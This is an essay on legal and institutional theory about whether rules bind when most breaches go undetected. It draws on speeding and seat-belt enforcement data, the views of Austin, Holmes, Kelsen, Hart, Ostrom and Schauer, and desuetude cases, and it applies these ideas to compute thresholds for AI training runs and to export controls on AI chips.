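# Do rules bind when most breaches go undetected? Enforcement and its limits, from legal theory to AI training runs and chips

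## Two senses in which a rule can bind, and where detection comes in

Nearly every country has speed limits, and drivers break them constantly. On 30 mph roads in Great Britain, 43% of cars exceeded the limit in 2024 at places where nothing in the road slowed them down, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025). In Norway, nearly 40% of all traffic moves above the limit. Elvik estimates in *Oppdagelsesrisiko for trafikkforseelser* (2024) that Norwegian authorities catch a little over ten speeding cases per million kilometres driven above the limit, so a driver can expect to cover close to 100,000 such kilometres between penalties. In the journal article *Risk of apprehension for road traffic law violations in Norway* (2025), Elvik calculates that an average driver could speed on every trip for eight to ten years before getting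 caught.

Figures like these raise doubts about whether drivers are still obliged to obey the speed limit and whether it affects how they drive. The word "binding" is used for both matters, and mixing them up causes much confusion. A rule binds in the first sense if it exists and imposes an obligation, whether or not anyone follows it. It binds in the second sense, or has practical force, if people act differently than they would without it.

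A rule that most people break can still have practical force. In September 2023 Wales cut the default speed limit on restricted roads, broadly the streets of built-up areas, from 30 to 20 mph. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* cover 38 sites on main through roads, most of them without humps or other physical obstacles. The mean speed there fell from 28.5 mph before the change to 25.2 mph in summer 2025, so the average vehicle had slowed but was still 5.2 mph over the new limit. At five other sites, in Wrexham, the limit went back up to 30 mph during 2025, and the mean speed rose from 25.5 mph in July to 27.9 mph in September. Transport for Wales warns against generalising from those five sites, which supplied only two weeks of data under the restored limit, and neither comparison has a control group. But speeds moved in the same direction as the limit both times, which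 a general drift in driving habits would not easily explain.

Conversely, people may comply with a rule mainly for reasons other than the rule itself. In Norway, 97.8% of light-vehicle traffic travels with seat belts fastened, although the risk of a fine for not wearing one has dropped steeply. Elvik suggests that seat-belt reminders, now fitted in more than nine out of ten cars, are a likely reason. Compliance rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a rule has practical force.

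Legal philosophers use the terms validity and efficacy for part of this distinction. A rule is valid if it belongs to a legal or institutional system, usually because someone made it in the recognised way. Its efficacy is the degree to which people follow it, or officials apply it when someone breaks it. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) that the law against theft remains valid for a thief who steals, even if the thief escapes and the judge never gets to apply it. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart agreed about individual rules. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he found no necessary connection between a particular rule's validity and its efficacy, unless the system has a rule under which long-disused laws lapse (desuetude).

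Both men treated a legal system as a whole differently from a single rule. Kelsen held that a rule is valid only if the system it belongs to is generally effective, and Hart thought it normally pointless to discuss the validity of rules in a system that everyone had abandoned. Norway's speed limits remain valid despite a great deal of speeding, because the country's legal system mostly works.

### From breach to penalty

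Enforcement means finding breaches, tracing them to someone and imposing consequences. Penalizing a driver for speeding takes four steps. A person or an instrument has to observe the breach. Someone has to attribute it to a particular driver, which takes extra work when a camera has recorded only a number plate. An official has to decide to pursue the case, and a court or agency has to impose the penalty. Each step applies only to cases that passed the previous one, so the overall chance of a penalty is the product of the chances at each step.

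Suppose that officials observe 20% of the breaches of some rule, attribute half of those, and go on to punish half of the breaches they have attributed, counting pursuit and punishment together. Then

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05

and one breach in twenty leads to a penalty. The detection probability, meaning the chance that someone notices a given breach and traces it to the person responsible, is 10% in this example. The sanction probability is the detection probability multiplied by the chance that a detected breach leads to punishment, and here it is 5%. When criminologists speak of the "certainty" of punishment they mean the sanction probability: the criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence* (2017), defines certainty as the probability of a legal sanction given that someone has committed a crime. Economists put the same quantity into their formula for deterrence.

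Because the probabilities multiply, a weak link early in the chain limits the chance of a sanction, however strong the later links are. If prosecutors in the example took up every case they could attribute to someone, and won them all, the probability of a sanction would rise only to 10%. If every detected breach could also be attributed, it would rise to 20%. Raising it further would require detecting more breaches.

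A small chance of being penalized also adds up for people who keep breaking the rule. If each breach carries an independent 5% chance of a penalty, somebody who breaks the rule fourteen times has a slightly better than even chance of at least one penalty, while somebody who needs to break it only once faces just the 5%.

Most speeding cases drop out at the first link. Snow and Lam, in *Speeding offence detection and disposal in England and Wales, 2018-19*, counted 2,386,780 detected speeding offences. According to the RAC Foundation's summary of their figures, *Nearly 2.4 million speeding offences detected in 2018-19 in England and Wales*, 44% of these ended in a speed awareness course, 34% in a fixed penalty and 10% in court action, while the authorities cancelled the remaining 12%. Most detected offences therefore led to a course, a penalty or court action. The Norwegian figure of ten per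 million kilometres covers most of the chain at once, because Elvik counted penalties and police charges, which exclude breaches that a patrol noticed but let go.

The perceived detection probability is how likely drivers think they are to be caught, which is separate from how likely they actually are. Norwegian surveys asked licence holders how often the police would catch someone who always drove 15 km/h too fast on an 80 km/h road without cameras. In 2010 the average answer was about five times the true frequency. Elvik reports that by 2024 it was a little over twice as high, and that the people who drove most had the most realistic idea.

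### The unknown breach rate

Calculating any of these probabilities requires the total number of breaches, which nobody knows. Official records are a poor substitute because they grow when the police look harder. In 2018–19, according to the RAC Foundation, the West Yorkshire force caught 181,867 people speeding and the Wiltshire force caught 807. West Yorkshire has roughly three times as many inhabitants, so its force caught about seventy times as many people per inhabitant, far more than any difference in driving could plausibly explain.

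Records can mislead about trends in the same way. Norwegian authorities issued 54,094 fines for unfastened seat belts in 2006 and 2,763 in 2022, a fall of 95%. Over the same years, the share of light-vehicle traffic without belts fastened fell by about three quarters, from 8.6% to 2.2%. The offence became much rarer, but the decline was smaller than the fines alone would suggest.

Researchers have three main ways around the problem. One is a random audit, in which an inspector picks cases at random and examines each thoroughly, so that the breach rate in the sample can be used to estimate the rate in the whole population. Tax authorities do this with tax returns. The method misses breaches that even a thorough examination can't find, and it is less reliable if people can decline to take part. When Norwegian researchers tested drivers for alcohol and drugs at the roadside in 2005–06, 12% refused,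 and drivers who had been drinking had a reason to do so. Later alcohol checks by the traffic police avoided this difficulty because drivers were not allowed to refuse.

Surveys ask people what they do. They are cheap and can also ask why people break a rule. The Department for Transport reproduces a motoring survey in which 52% of those who admitted to speeding on 20 mph roads said the limit was wrong for the road. But surveys rely on people remembering accurately and answering honestly.

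Physical traces can reveal breaches that nobody has admitted. A counter in the road registers passing vehicles whether or not their drivers would admit to being there, and instruments that sample the air can detect a prohibited gas that no factory has declared. Such traces can show that breaches are happening, and roughly how many, but often not who is responsible.

Even with good instruments, the measured rate of speeding depends on where the counters are and what counts as a breach. The Department for Transport uses 78 counters placed away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras to learn what speeds drivers choose when they are free to choose. It expects the share of drivers speeding across the whole road network to be lower than the 43% recorded at these sites. Only 4% of cars on the 30 mph roads were more than 10 mph over the limit, so the same traffic looks fairly orderly if only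 those cars are counted.

Uncertainty about the number of breaches makes the probability of detection uncertain too. Norwegian estimates of the share of driving done with a phone in hand range from 0.9% in 2013 to 5.0% in 2018, and Elvik set aside the lower figure as unreasonably low. If the number of fines is held fixed, a fivefold increase in estimated offending reduces the estimated risk of a fine to a fifth. It is therefore worth asking how the total was estimated when someone states confidently that "only 2% of offenders are caught".

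### Four kinds of non-enforcement

A rule may go unenforced for quite different reasons, and a low count of penalties does not distinguish between them.

Some breaches go undetected because no available method would reveal them. Driving under the influence of medicines comes close to this. Elvik estimated about one detected case per million kilometres of such driving in 2017, compared with 37 per million for driving with alcohol in 2022. Much of the difference is probably because a breath test detects alcohol at the roadside in moments, while detecting medicines generally requires laboratory analysis.

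Other breaches go undetected because nobody looks, though anyone who looked could see them. Wiltshire's 807 speeders are probably an example. The equipment for measuring speed exists and other forces use it, but a force that makes little use of it lacks the money, staff or interest.

Officials also tolerate some of the breaches they notice. Norwegian authorities seldom react to drivers who are less than 6 km/h over the limit, though driving at 50.1 km/h in a 50 zone is already illegal. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, describe such limits as soft constraints, closer to targets than to strict limits, and note that "speed creep" draws no institutional response.

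In the remaining case, officials see the breach and might well act, but something blocks the prosecution. In the United States, for example, federal law prohibits growing and selling cannabis, yet businesses in many states do both openly. Congress has left that prohibition in place but barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical cannabis schemes. These breaches are easy to detect, but the probability of a sanction is close to zero.

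These differences determine whether a breach calls for better instruments, because no one can detect it, or for political resolve, because officials have seen it and chosen to overlook it. They also bear on whether the rule still exists. An undetected theft is not evidence of whether judges accept the law against theft, but open and lasting tolerance can cast doubt on a rule. If everybody knows that the police never act below 56 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, one may fairly ask whether the limit is still 50.

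### Training runs and AI chips

Rules on artificial intelligence raise the same two questions. Current AI models consist largely of huge sets of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Computers pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations it takes. An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing vast numbers of these operations in parallel, and data centres use thousands of them. Some laws attach duties to any training run above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation, and export controls forbid the sale of certain chips to certain buyers. The true number of breaches is hard to know, because a finished model does not carry a reliable record of how much computation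 went into it, and a chip can pass through several resellers after a lawful first sale. The number on record therefore depends on how hard agencies look. The largest training runs are harder to hide than a speeding car on an empty road, because they are few and expensive and need a great deal of electricity, but a developer may need to break the rule only once.

The relevant theories mostly address one question or the other. Some theorists hold that a sanction is what makes a rule, while Hart holds that rules exist because officials and others accept them as standards. Both views address the first question, whether a rule exists. Economists who treat a penalty as a price address the second question, what changes conduct, as do psychologists and sociologists who attribute compliance mainly to legitimacy and shared norms. The economists can disagree entirely with the psychologists and sociologists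 about why people obey without disagreeing about what the law is.

Theorists who see rules as patterns of mutual expectation try to answer both questions together. They treat an institution as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own conduct while the others keep to theirs, so a rule that guided nobody's conduct would hardly count as part of it. Muthoo and Shepsle point out that much formal work on institutions assumes that rules bind, and so has no place for a player who breaks one. Theories built that way have difficulty accounting for speed limits, which drivers often break.

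## The view that a sanction is what makes a rule

One long tradition in legal thought holds that a rule differs from advice or a request because somebody stands ready to sanction those who ignore it. A driver who can exceed the speed limit for years without a fine may come to think of it as advice, and this tradition comes close to the same conclusion. Versions of the view differ on how likely the sanction has to be.

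The English jurist John Austin gave the classic statement of this view in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). For Austin, a person gives a command if they want someone else to do something, make this known, and are able and willing to harm the other for not doing it. The tone is irrelevant. Austin counts as a command a petition, described by Tacitus, that some soldiers made to a son of Vespasian in the form of a prayer nobody could refuse. An order from someone who can't or won't do any harm is only a wish, however stern the wording. The person exposed to the harm has a duty, and the harm is the sanction. A law is a command that covers a whole class of acts, such as theft.

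Austin thought that even a feeble sanction creates a duty, which exists "where there is the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil". The size of the harm and the chance of incurring it were, in his view, "foreign to the matter in question". The philosopher William Paley had held that only a "violent" motive can oblige. Austin replied that no motive makes obedience certain, so if obligation required one that did, there could be no duties at all. Raising the chance or the harm makes obedience more likely, which Austin described as greater efficacy and also as a stronger obligation.

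For Austin, any chance of a penalty, however small, is enough for a duty to exist, and the size of the chance affects only how well the rule works. Norway's speeding drivers therefore have a duty to slow down, however rarely they are fined. His account has difficulty only when there is no chance of a penalty at all. A reward can't replace the missing penalty, because in Austin's view the hope of a benefit can tempt people but never oblige them.

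### Holmes's bad man and Kelsen's judge

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that lawyers study prediction, because people pay them to say when someone risks running into the power of the state. To keep law apart from morals, he advised looking at it as a "bad man" would, who cares only about the material consequences. This man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts are likely to do and has no interest in axioms of justice. Holmes said that prophecies of what courts will do were all he meant by the law. A legal duty is then a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or omitting certain things.

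Holmes accepted much of this view. He said the duty to keep a contract means only a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it. He asked what difference the bad man would see between a fine and a tax of the same amount on the same act, and could think of only two further legal consequences of calling the act wrong, both minor. He also cited the naturalist Louis Agassiz's remark that a German population would revolt if the price of a glass of beer rose by two cents. Holmes said a statute that provoked such a revolt would be "empty words" because nobody could enforce it. He denied that this was cynical. He offered it as a way of learning the law, and he thought that practicing law tends to make people better citizens.

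Kelsen agreed that sanctions are essential to law but placed them in the content of the rule. In his account, morality forbids murder by requiring people not to kill, while law forbids it by providing that if someone commits murder, a person designated by the legal order shall apply coercion to the murderer. An act is legally forbidden when it is the condition for a sanction. A legal norm is in this sense a direction to officials, and it remains in force even when a murderer escapes.

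Kelsen also saw a flaw in Austin's starting point. A bandit who demands money has the power and intention to do harm, so Austin's definition gives the victim a duty to pay, which Kelsen thought plainly wrong. An adult's order binds a child if the adult is the child's parent or teacher, but not if the adult is merely stronger. The bandit lacks authorisation, which only another norm can supply.

### The "or else" in a grammar of institutions

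In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom turned the sanction into a test that researchers can apply to actual texts. They regard institutions as enduring regularities of human action, partly structured by rules, norms and shared strategies, and they break statements of all three kinds into components. An example is a simplified export control under which a company must not ship a high-performance AI chip to a listed country without a licence, or else it pays a fine.

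| Component | What it specifies | In the export rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the statement covers | Any company |
| Deontic | Whether they must, must not or may act | Must not |
| Aim | The action or outcome | Ship a high-performance AI chip |
| Conditions | When, where and how the statement applies | When the destination is a listed country and the company has no licence |
| Or else | The consequence of a breach | A fine |

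A statement with all five components is a rule. Without the fine, it is a norm, which is roughly what an industry pledge is. Without the "must not" as well, it is a shared strategy, in which companies without a licence don't ship such chips to listed countries, because each finds this prudent given what it expects the others to do.

In a revised version of the grammar, Ostrom (2005) sets three conditions that an "or else" written into a statute must meet to make a rule. People must have chosen the consequence collectively. Another rule or norm must change what somebody may or must do once a breach occurs, so that, for example, officials who normally have no right to a company's money may or must take some of it. And somebody must have the task of monitoring, even if only to report breaches to others. For the export rule, this means customs officers or inspectors whose job includes finding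 out where the chips went. The state needn't be involved. A village that threatens to impound livestock for trampling its irrigation channels has a rule if the villagers accept that certain people are to keep watch and impound the animals. A sign asking office workers to wipe out the microwave, by contrast, expresses a norm.

Ostrom uses a small game to show what the people behind the clause contribute. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets c. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, which is more than c, so the temptation to defect is 1 − c. A norm adds pride and esteem for cooperating, and guilt and shame for defecting. Call the sum of these δ. A rule adds a fine f, a monitor and a sanctioner. If both of them do their jobs, cooperating with a cooperator is the better choice when

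f + δ > 1 − c

With c at 0.6 and δ at 0.1, the fine has to exceed 0.3. But if the monitor does nothing, the fine disappears, along with the esteem and shame that depend on other people knowing, and only private pride and guilt remain. For that round, the players have the same incentives as under an unmonitored norm.

The monitor and the sanctioner need their own reasons to act, such as pay, social pressure, conviction, or the risk of a penalty for neglecting the job. In Ostrom's example, a rule binds the players, but the monitor and the sanctioner are subject only to norms, because nobody punishes them for neglect. Crawford and Ostrom thus allow a sanctioned rule to depend ultimately on norms that have no sanction behind them.

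### The fugitive who still has a duty

Hart criticized the theory in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, another chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He accepted its starting point, that law makes some conduct non-optional. He also saw that defining duty as the chance of punishment had appealed to so many later theorists because it replaced a mysterious invisible bond with something as empirical as the terms of science.

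Hart's argument starts with a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money. We would say that the victim was obliged to pay, but not that he had an obligation to. "Obliged" here mainly describes the victim's beliefs and motives: he expected harm and paid to avoid it. Such beliefs and motives are neither sufficient nor necessary for an obligation. Someone who has to report for military service has that obligation even if he is sure he will never be found out. Nor would we say the victim was obliged to pay if the gunman had only threatened to pinch him, so the threat of Austin's "smallest evil" isn't enough even to make someone obliged.

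Austin avoided part of this problem by defining duty by the actual chance that a person who disobeys will be harmed, whatever that person believes. Hart had two objections, and the one he called fundamental is that a prediction of punishment leaves out the fact that breaking a rule is a reason for punishing and justifies it. A judge sentences a thief because of the theft, not to confirm a prediction about what judges do.

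The other objection is simpler. Suppose a man liable for military service has fled the country, or has bribed the police or the court, and has no chance of being punished for staying away. If "he has an obligation to report" meant "he is likely to suffer if he doesn't", it would be a contradiction to say that he has the obligation but will certainly escape punishment. People say such things all the time, and everyone understands them. So the two quoted statements must mean different things, even though they are usually true together.

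Hart conceded that in an ordinary legal system there may be little or no point in talking about particular people's obligations unless sanctions are likely in general. Someone who says that a person has an obligation presupposes a working system of sanctions, much as someone who calls a batsman out presupposes that the players, umpire and scorer will do the usual things. But the speaker doesn't assert that this particular person will be punished for a breach.

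A defender of Austin can reply that a duty consists in being liable to a sanction, however unlikely the sanction may be. Austin himself spoke of duty as "liability or obnoxiousness" to the threatened evil. If "liable" means running some real risk, the fugitive isn't liable, and the objection stands. It could instead mean that officials would punish the man if they got hold of him. On that reading the fugitive is liable, and so is anyone whose breach has gone unnoticed, so the theory is compatible with a low detection rate. But the man who bribed the court still isn't liable, because the judge already has him in court and is going to let him go. To call him liable as well, the defender has to mean that the court ought to punish him.

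By taking that step, the defender adopts Kelsen's position and gives up most of what made the theory attractive. Austin explained duty by facts about power and harm that an observer could check. A court's duty to punish someone is not such a fact, because it presupposes a rule about what courts must do. If that rule also needs a sanction to be a rule, somebody must be ready to punish the judge, somebody else must be ready to punish that person, and so on up to an official whom nobody will punish. Either that official has no duty, or some duties exist without sanctions. Hart accepts that some do, and looks for the basis of such rules in the attitudes of the people who use them.

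Hart also objected that much of the law imposes no duties. Some rules give people the power to legislate, judge or make contracts, and he thought that treating these as fragments of threats distorts how people use them. According to *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for encoding texts in the grammar, Frantz and Siddiki's revision similarly recognises constitutive statements, which define actors, actions and statuses, as well as statements that regulate conduct. The export rule, for example, needs a definition of "high-performance AI chip", but the definition itself imposes no duty that someone could be fined for breaching.

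### Coercion as typical of law

Most legal philosophers thought Hart had refuted Austin, but the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer disagreed. In *Was Austin Right after All?* he argues that the difference between being obliged and having an obligation supports Hart less than people suppose, and that whether Austin was right depends on what a theory of law is for. One conceivable legal system without sanctions refutes Austin if the aim is, as the philosopher Joseph Raz held, to find the features that law must have anywhere. But if the aim is to understand law as people live under it, a theory that treats coercion as marginal is poor even if everything in it is true.

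In *The Force of Law* (2015), Schauer accepts Hart's point that a definition of law must allow for law without coercion, but denies that much follows from it. The New Rambler's *Coercion and the Law* quotes his comparison: "Coercion may be to law what flying is to birds". Some birds don't fly, so flight can't be part of the definition of "bird", but nobody would study birds and ignore flight. Schauer also doubts that reasoning alone can settle the matter. He examines Hart's "puzzled man", who would willingly do what the law requires if told what it was, and it is an empirical question how many such people there are.

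The 2016 review *The Place of Force in General Jurisprudence* accepts much of Schauer's criticism of his fellow philosophers but objects that his framework can't distinguish law from other social practices that use force. Kelsen's bandit raises the same problem. A protection racket coerces reliably, so Schauer needs something besides coercion to explain why its demands are not law. He can answer that he never claimed coercion is what distinguishes law, but then his account leaves open what a rule is. A review in the online journal Jotwell credits Schauer with observing that the authorisation of coercive enforcement is ubiquitous in law, but a state can authorise penalties that its officials almost never impose.

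The grammar of institutions separates rules from norms by whether they carry an "or else", but this test has run into trouble. In a conference paper, Schlüter and Theesfeld (2008) argue that outside routine behaviour one can always assume some "or else", if only guilt or a neighbour's displeasure. They add that people often don't know what would happen if they disobeyed, and act on emotion instead. If nearly every norm has a consequence attached, and many people bound by a rule don't know its penalty, an "or else" no longer separates norms from rules. They propose a scale of how serious the sanction is, distinguishing automatic, emotional and more tangible sanctions such as fines. In the published version, *The grammar of institutions* (2010), they treat moral and emotional factors as central to whether institutions work.

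Ostrom can partly answer them, since her "or else" requires a collective decision and people with assigned tasks, and a neighbour's frown involves neither. Their point about awareness is harder to answer. A penalty can't deter exporters who have never heard of it, even if people are assigned to impose it. Statements are also hard to classify in practice. Watkins (2015) reports that researchers who applied the grammar to US policies classed most statements as norms, because they counted a tangible sanction only where the text stated it. Statutes commonly put their penalties in a separate section, so such a count may reflect where the drafters put the penalties and how far the coder read.

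### One breach in a thousand

Suppose officials punish one in every thousand breaches of the export rule. On Austin's view, even a 0.1% chance of punishment creates a duty, provided that everyone shares the risk. But the average may include people who run no risk at all. If every penalty comes from a single port, because the inspectors at all the others take bribes, then on Austin's test the statute binds only the exporters who use that port. This strange result is Hart's objection in another form.

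A lawyer could give Holmes's bad man two forecasts. If his case reaches court, he will almost certainly be fined. For any one shipment, though, the odds are 999 to 1 that nothing will happen. Holmes's definition of duty leaves open which forecast counts. If it is the forecast about a case that reaches court, the duty is intact however rarely breaches are detected. If it is the forecast about a single shipment, a man who ships once has hardly any duty, while a man who ships seven hundred times has about an even chance of at least one fine.

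Kelsen would call the rule valid in all thousand cases, as long as the legal system as a whole still works. In 999 of them, the direction to punish still applies, but officials fail to carry it out.

Ostrom's conditions include no minimum success rate. If inspectors and sanctioning officials have their positions and the authority to act, the export control is a rule even if they enforce it only once in a thousand times. If nobody has the job of checking where chips go, it is a norm, even if the statute threatens prison. Later work in the same tradition is stricter. *Crafting analytical tools to study institutional change* defines rules as shared understandings about enforced prescriptions, and a prescription enforced so rarely barely fits that definition. Placing the control on Schlüter and Theesfeld's scale would require knowing how seriously exporters take the fine. Schauer could count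 the statute as law without hesitation, but with penalties so rare, he would have to look for some other reason why exporters obey it, if they do.

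## Rules that exist because officials and others accept them

Hart built his account of rules up from small customs, such as men taking off their hats in church. A man who keeps his hat on can expect a rebuke, but nobody scolds a neighbour for staying home from the cinema, even though plenty of people go every weekend. In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro explains how Hart distinguished a social rule from a habit. People treat the behaviour a rule requires as a standard for everyone, criticise those who depart from it, and regard that criticism as legitimate. A habit, such as Shapiro's example of saying "um", needs none of this, and people may not even know they have it.

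Hart called the attitude behind a social rule the internal point of view. Someone who takes this point of view intends to follow the rule and uses it to judge other people's conduct. They don't have to think the rule is morally right. Hart allowed that people may accept rules out of self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do, and Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law just to collect a salary. Holmes's bad man may do everything the rule requires, but he doesn't accept it, because he would feel free to disobey if he could escape punishment.

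A custom of this kind exists only if most people both follow it and treat it as a standard, so secret breaches can destroy it. If everyone in a village condemns eating during a fast but nearly everyone eats in private, then on Hart's definition the village no longer has a rule of fasting, even if nobody has noticed. It may still have a rule against eating in public. Hart's account of statutes is different.

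### Why a statute can survive general disobedience

Besides rules that tell people what to do, a legal system has rules about rules, which Hart called secondary rules. The most important is the rule of recognition, which sets the tests that any other rule must pass to count as law. In *The Foundations of a Legal System* Hart traces the validity of an English by-law made by Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because a minister's order gave the council power to make it, the order is valid because a statute empowered the minister, and the statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes this last rule valid, and Hart compared asking whether it is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is itself correct. This rule exists because courts and other officials use it to identify the law, and an observer can check that they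 do.

Kelsen also traced the validity of each legal norm to a higher one, but he ended the chain with a presupposition, the basic norm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains, anyone who treats a country's first constitution as law has to presuppose its validity, since no higher legal norm authorised it. What they presuppose still depends on the facts, because the basic norm refers to the new government after a successful revolution.

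On Hart's account, a statute's validity depends on how officials identify the law, not on what the public does. Shapiro's example is jaywalking, which may be illegal even though everyone does it. Pedestrians in London routinely ignore red lights, which British law doesn't forbid. If Parliament banned this, the ban would be valid however many people kept crossing, and whether or not anyone saw them. A judge who never hears of a breach has no reason to abandon the rule of recognition.

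Secret misconduct by officials is more serious. If most judges sold their verdicts and only pretended to apply statutes, the practice that makes every statute valid would be a pretence.

Hart set two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist. Citizens must generally obey its valid rules, whether from fear or for any other reason. Officials must accept the rule of recognition, and the other rules about official conduct, as common standards. The first condition concerns obedience to the rules as a whole, so a system can still meet it when nearly everyone breaks one particular rule.

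### How much obedience a system needs

Legal philosophers use the term "efficacy condition" for the requirement that a legal system work as a whole. Kelsen, Hart and Raz all accepted it, and Kelsen wrote that the system's norms must be "by and large" effective. Hart mentioned the White Russian exile who still claims property under tsarist law. The claim is intelligible, but the legal system that would have upheld it no longer exists.

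None of these writers said much about what "by and large" means. The legal philosopher Thomas Adams tries to explain it in *The Efficacy Condition* (2020), starting with whose conduct counts. Hart looked only at whether citizens obey. Kelsen held that a norm is also effective if courts apply the sanction when someone breaks it. Adams prefers Kelsen's view, because the United States imprisons an exceptionally large number of people and nobody concludes that it lacks a legal system. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has objected that without general obedience a legal system would be hard to tell from an occupying army. Adams answers that legal enforcement responds to the breach of an existing rule and follows formal procedures, while an army can use force for any purpose.

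Adams modifies Kelsen's view by counting a law as effective if officials could enforce it, even when prosecutors drop cases or people decide not to sue. He regards only an inability to enforce as a failure. He is thinking of discretion to prosecute, but the distinction applies to detection too. Police in Wiltshire could catch many more speeding drivers if they tried, so the speed limit there is enforceable. If no available method would reveal a breach, officials can't enforce the rule against it, and the rule is effective only to the extent that people obey it anyway.

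It is also unclear whether the law has to cause the conduct that conforms to it. Coincidence is not enough, since a tide that happened to turn when King Canute ordered it back would not have been obeying him. But most people refrain from murder for reasons unrelated to the criminal law. Schauer would say that people obey the law only if they would have acted differently without it. Adams finds this too strict and asks instead whether people would still comply if their other reasons disappeared.

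Even that test assumes people know the law. Studies in the United States, Britain and Australia since the 1970s have repeatedly found that people answer questions about their legal rights and duties little better than chance, and tend to mistake their own moral views for the law. When people conform without knowing the law, Adams counts it as effective if officials could enforce it against them should they stop conforming.

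This test may be too generous. If a legislature wrote down what people already do, its laws would count as effective even if nobody had read or acted on them. The test is also close to circular, because officials can enforce rules only where courts and police already function, and a theory of efficacy was supposed to explain what it means for them to function. This is a problem for defining a legal system, but it matters less for judging whether one neglected rule is effective, since the courts and police are then already in place.

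Nobody has put a figure on how much conformity a legal system needs in order to exist. Adams accepts that the boundary is vague, like the one between legitimate and illegitimate government. One could require that people follow the rules more often than not in more than half of the main areas of law, such as criminal, family, contract and employment law. By that standard, a country whose traffic law had collapsed completely could still have a legal system.

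### Kelsen's later view of single rules

In *General Theory of Norms*, published in 1979 after his death, Kelsen also made the validity of a single rule depend partly on its efficacy. Luka Burazin (2021) reconstructs the conditions in *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity in Kelsen's General Theory of Norms*. A rule doesn't have to be effective to become valid, because it becomes valid when someone with authority makes it, before anybody has had a chance to follow it. But people must be able both to follow the rule and to break it, and officials must be able both to apply it and to fail to. A law requiring people to live forever would never become valid, because nobody could follow it, and neither would one requiring them to die, because nobody could break it.

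At first, the law against murder is only conditionally valid. It becomes fully valid for a particular case once a court finds that, say, John has committed murder and accepts that it must order his imprisonment. By this reasoning, the law remains only conditionally valid for a murder that no court hears about. If a judge refuses to apply a rule and the decision becomes final, the rule doesn't become fully valid for that case, but other judges can still apply it in other cases.

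A rule stops being valid if the legislature repeals it, its term runs out, or following or applying it becomes impossible. A general rule can also lapse through neglect, when people mostly stop following it and officials mostly stop applying it to those who break it. Kelsen's example is a ban on selling alcohol that sellers defy and the authorities no longer apply. If the courts still punished most of the sellers, the ban would remain valid despite the defiance. Orders about particular people don't lapse through neglect. An order to imprison someone remains valid until officials can no longer carry it out, for instance because the person has died.

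Burazin finds a stricter condition implied elsewhere in the book. Even a rule that most people follow would lose its efficacy, and with it its validity, if officials generally failed to apply it to the few who break it. Read literally, this would threaten any rule whose breaches are rarely sanctioned, but that depends on what counts as failing to apply a rule. In Kelsen's formulation, a court must order a sanction if it *finds* that someone has committed theft, and a court that never hears of a theft has not found one. But Kelsen also said that a rule nobody ever applies can be effective only if no breaches occur, and undetected breaches do occur. His wording doesn't settle whether an undetected breach counts as a failure to apply the rule.

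Burazin rejects the idea that neglect alone ends a rule's validity, arguing that Kelsen gave no good reason for it. The basic norm requires only that the legal system as a whole be effective, and while it is, a dormant rule can come back into use. It would also be odd if judges had a legal duty to apply the law but could abolish it by not applying it. Burazin concludes that a statute made by a legislature loses its validity through ineffectiveness only if it can no longer be effective, or if enough of the system's other rules fail. This is persuasive as an account of what validity requires in every legal system, but a particular system can still adopt a rule that long-disused laws lapse, as Hart recognised, and some systems have.

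### Desuetude in the courts

The Digest of Justinian, the sixth-century collection of Roman legal writings, gives the classic argument for desuetude. Statutes bind people only because they have accepted them, so they can also repeal a statute by silent agreement, shown in their conduct. Scots law keeps a narrow version, which requires an established contrary practice as well as long neglect. English courts have been much less receptive. In 1818 the Court of King's Bench held that a man accused of murder could still claim trial by combat, and Parliament had to abolish the practice by statute.

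Federal courts in the United States have also refused to treat disuse as repeal. A leading example is the Supreme Court's *District of Columbia v. Thompson Co* (1953), which concerned Acts of 1872 and 1873 that prohibited restaurants in Washington from refusing to serve Black customers. For 75 years the city had licensed restaurants without regard to these Acts. The Court held that repealing laws is as much a job for the legislature as making them, and that officials can't repeal them by neglect. Long disuse might be a reason for leniency towards someone who didn't know the law existed, but it didn't affect the law's validity.

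West Virginia's highest court took the other view in a case about an embezzler. The manager of an oil company had taken $395,515, and the owner's son, a lawyer named Charles Printz, negotiated to get it back. He eventually gave the manager a choice between a strict repayment plan and prosecution. The state bar's ethics committee recommended a public reprimand. Printz also appeared to have broken a statute of 1923 that made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting. Justice Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz*, wrote that a penal statute may become void through desuetude on three conditions:

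- The statute prohibits only acts that are wrong because the law forbids them, not acts that are wrong in themselves.
- People have violated it openly, notoriously and pervasively for a long time.
- Officials have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

Under the first condition, the law against axe murder stays in force even after fifty years without a prosecution. The 1923 statute met all three conditions. The last reported prosecution was in 1938, and lawyers treated bargaining for repayment instead of prosecution as an accepted strategy. The court held the statute void to the extent that it prevented victims from seeking such a bargain, and dismissed the charges. Neely added that the legislature could revive any such statute by passing it again.

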